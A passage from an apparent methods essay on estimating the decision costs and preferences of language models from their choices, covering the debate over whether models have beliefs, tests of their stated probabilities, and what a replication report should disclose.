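Fitting these costs requires a number for what the model believes, and some people object that a language model has no beliefs. Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) satirizes the resulting arguments. Her speaker replaces "beliefs" with "pseudo-probability vectors" but still can't satisfy the audience. The speaker points out that people's stated beliefs are also unstable and depend on how the question is asked. In the comments, one reader answers that the word "belief" invites people to think of a machine as a person. Another compares the research to Rust's 1987 study, which used Harold Zurcher's decisions to infer how he chose when to replace bus engines.

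For estimation, a stated probability only has to help predict the model's choices. A researcher can test this by replacing it with the true frequency of the illness, or with the same number for every patient, and seeing which version best predicts new decisions. If the model's stated probability predicts best, it is useful for estimation, whatever we call it.

Bryan Wilder, who worked on the diagnosis study, argues in *do llms have beliefs* that predicting an agent's behavior is necessary but not sufficient for attributing beliefs to it, because strange enough beliefs and preferences can explain any behavior. He considers the word "belief" useful only if the agent behaves much as a rational agent with sensible beliefs would. He describes a test from an earlier paper by the same group, *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). If a model's stated probability contains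 everything it knows about a patient, then once we know that probability, learning the true diagnosis shouldn't help us predict the model's decision any better. According to Wilder, strong models come close to meeting this condition in simple tasks.

Other evidence is less favorable. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that models revise their probabilities almost as Bayes' rule requires under some methods of presenting evidence, but follow a learned heuristic under others. The probability a researcher obtains may therefore depend on how the evidence is presented. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what conditions a representation inside a model must meet to count as belief-like, which choices alone can't settle.

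Systematic error in the stated probabilities is the main danger to the fitted costs. Random errors seem to matter little. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, the median cost ratios under the basic prompt moved by at most 2.5%. But suppose a model stops ruling out illness once its stated probability of illness passes 10%. If deferring costs 0.5, a missed illness appears to cost 5. If the model acts on probabilities half as large as those it states, the true cutoff is 5% and a missed illness costs 10. Adding random noise to the stated probabilities would not reveal this error.

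### What to disclose

Other researchers need enough information to repeat these tests. The table shows what a report on the agent with a guilt weight of 0.75 would have to include, assuming the agent gave no invalid answers.

| Item | Entry for this agent |
|---|---|
| Menus | Keep ten dollars and leave two, or split equally with six each (menu 1) or four each (menu 2) |
| Prompts | Full text, including system instructions and any wordings tried and dropped |
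| Model and sampling | Exact version and date, temperature 1, top-p 1, no reasoning, a new conversation for every run |
| Runs and invalid answers | 100 runs per menu, with no refusals or unreadable answers |
| Normalization | Weight on own payoff fixed at 1, λ in dollars |
| Uncertainty | 95% profile interval for guilt from 0.67 to 0.95, excluding quirks of menus and wording |
| Held-out fit | None, since two parameters fit two menus perfectly |
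| Range of situations | One other player, the agent always eight dollars ahead if it keeps the money, no test of envy or larger stakes |

The raw counts for each menu should accompany the table so that readers can fit a different utility function, check for separation, or find out whether several sets of weights fit equally well. The normalization also needs a full description. For example, a reader has to undo the logarithms and swap the letters before comparing Cook and colleagues' weights with those from other studies.
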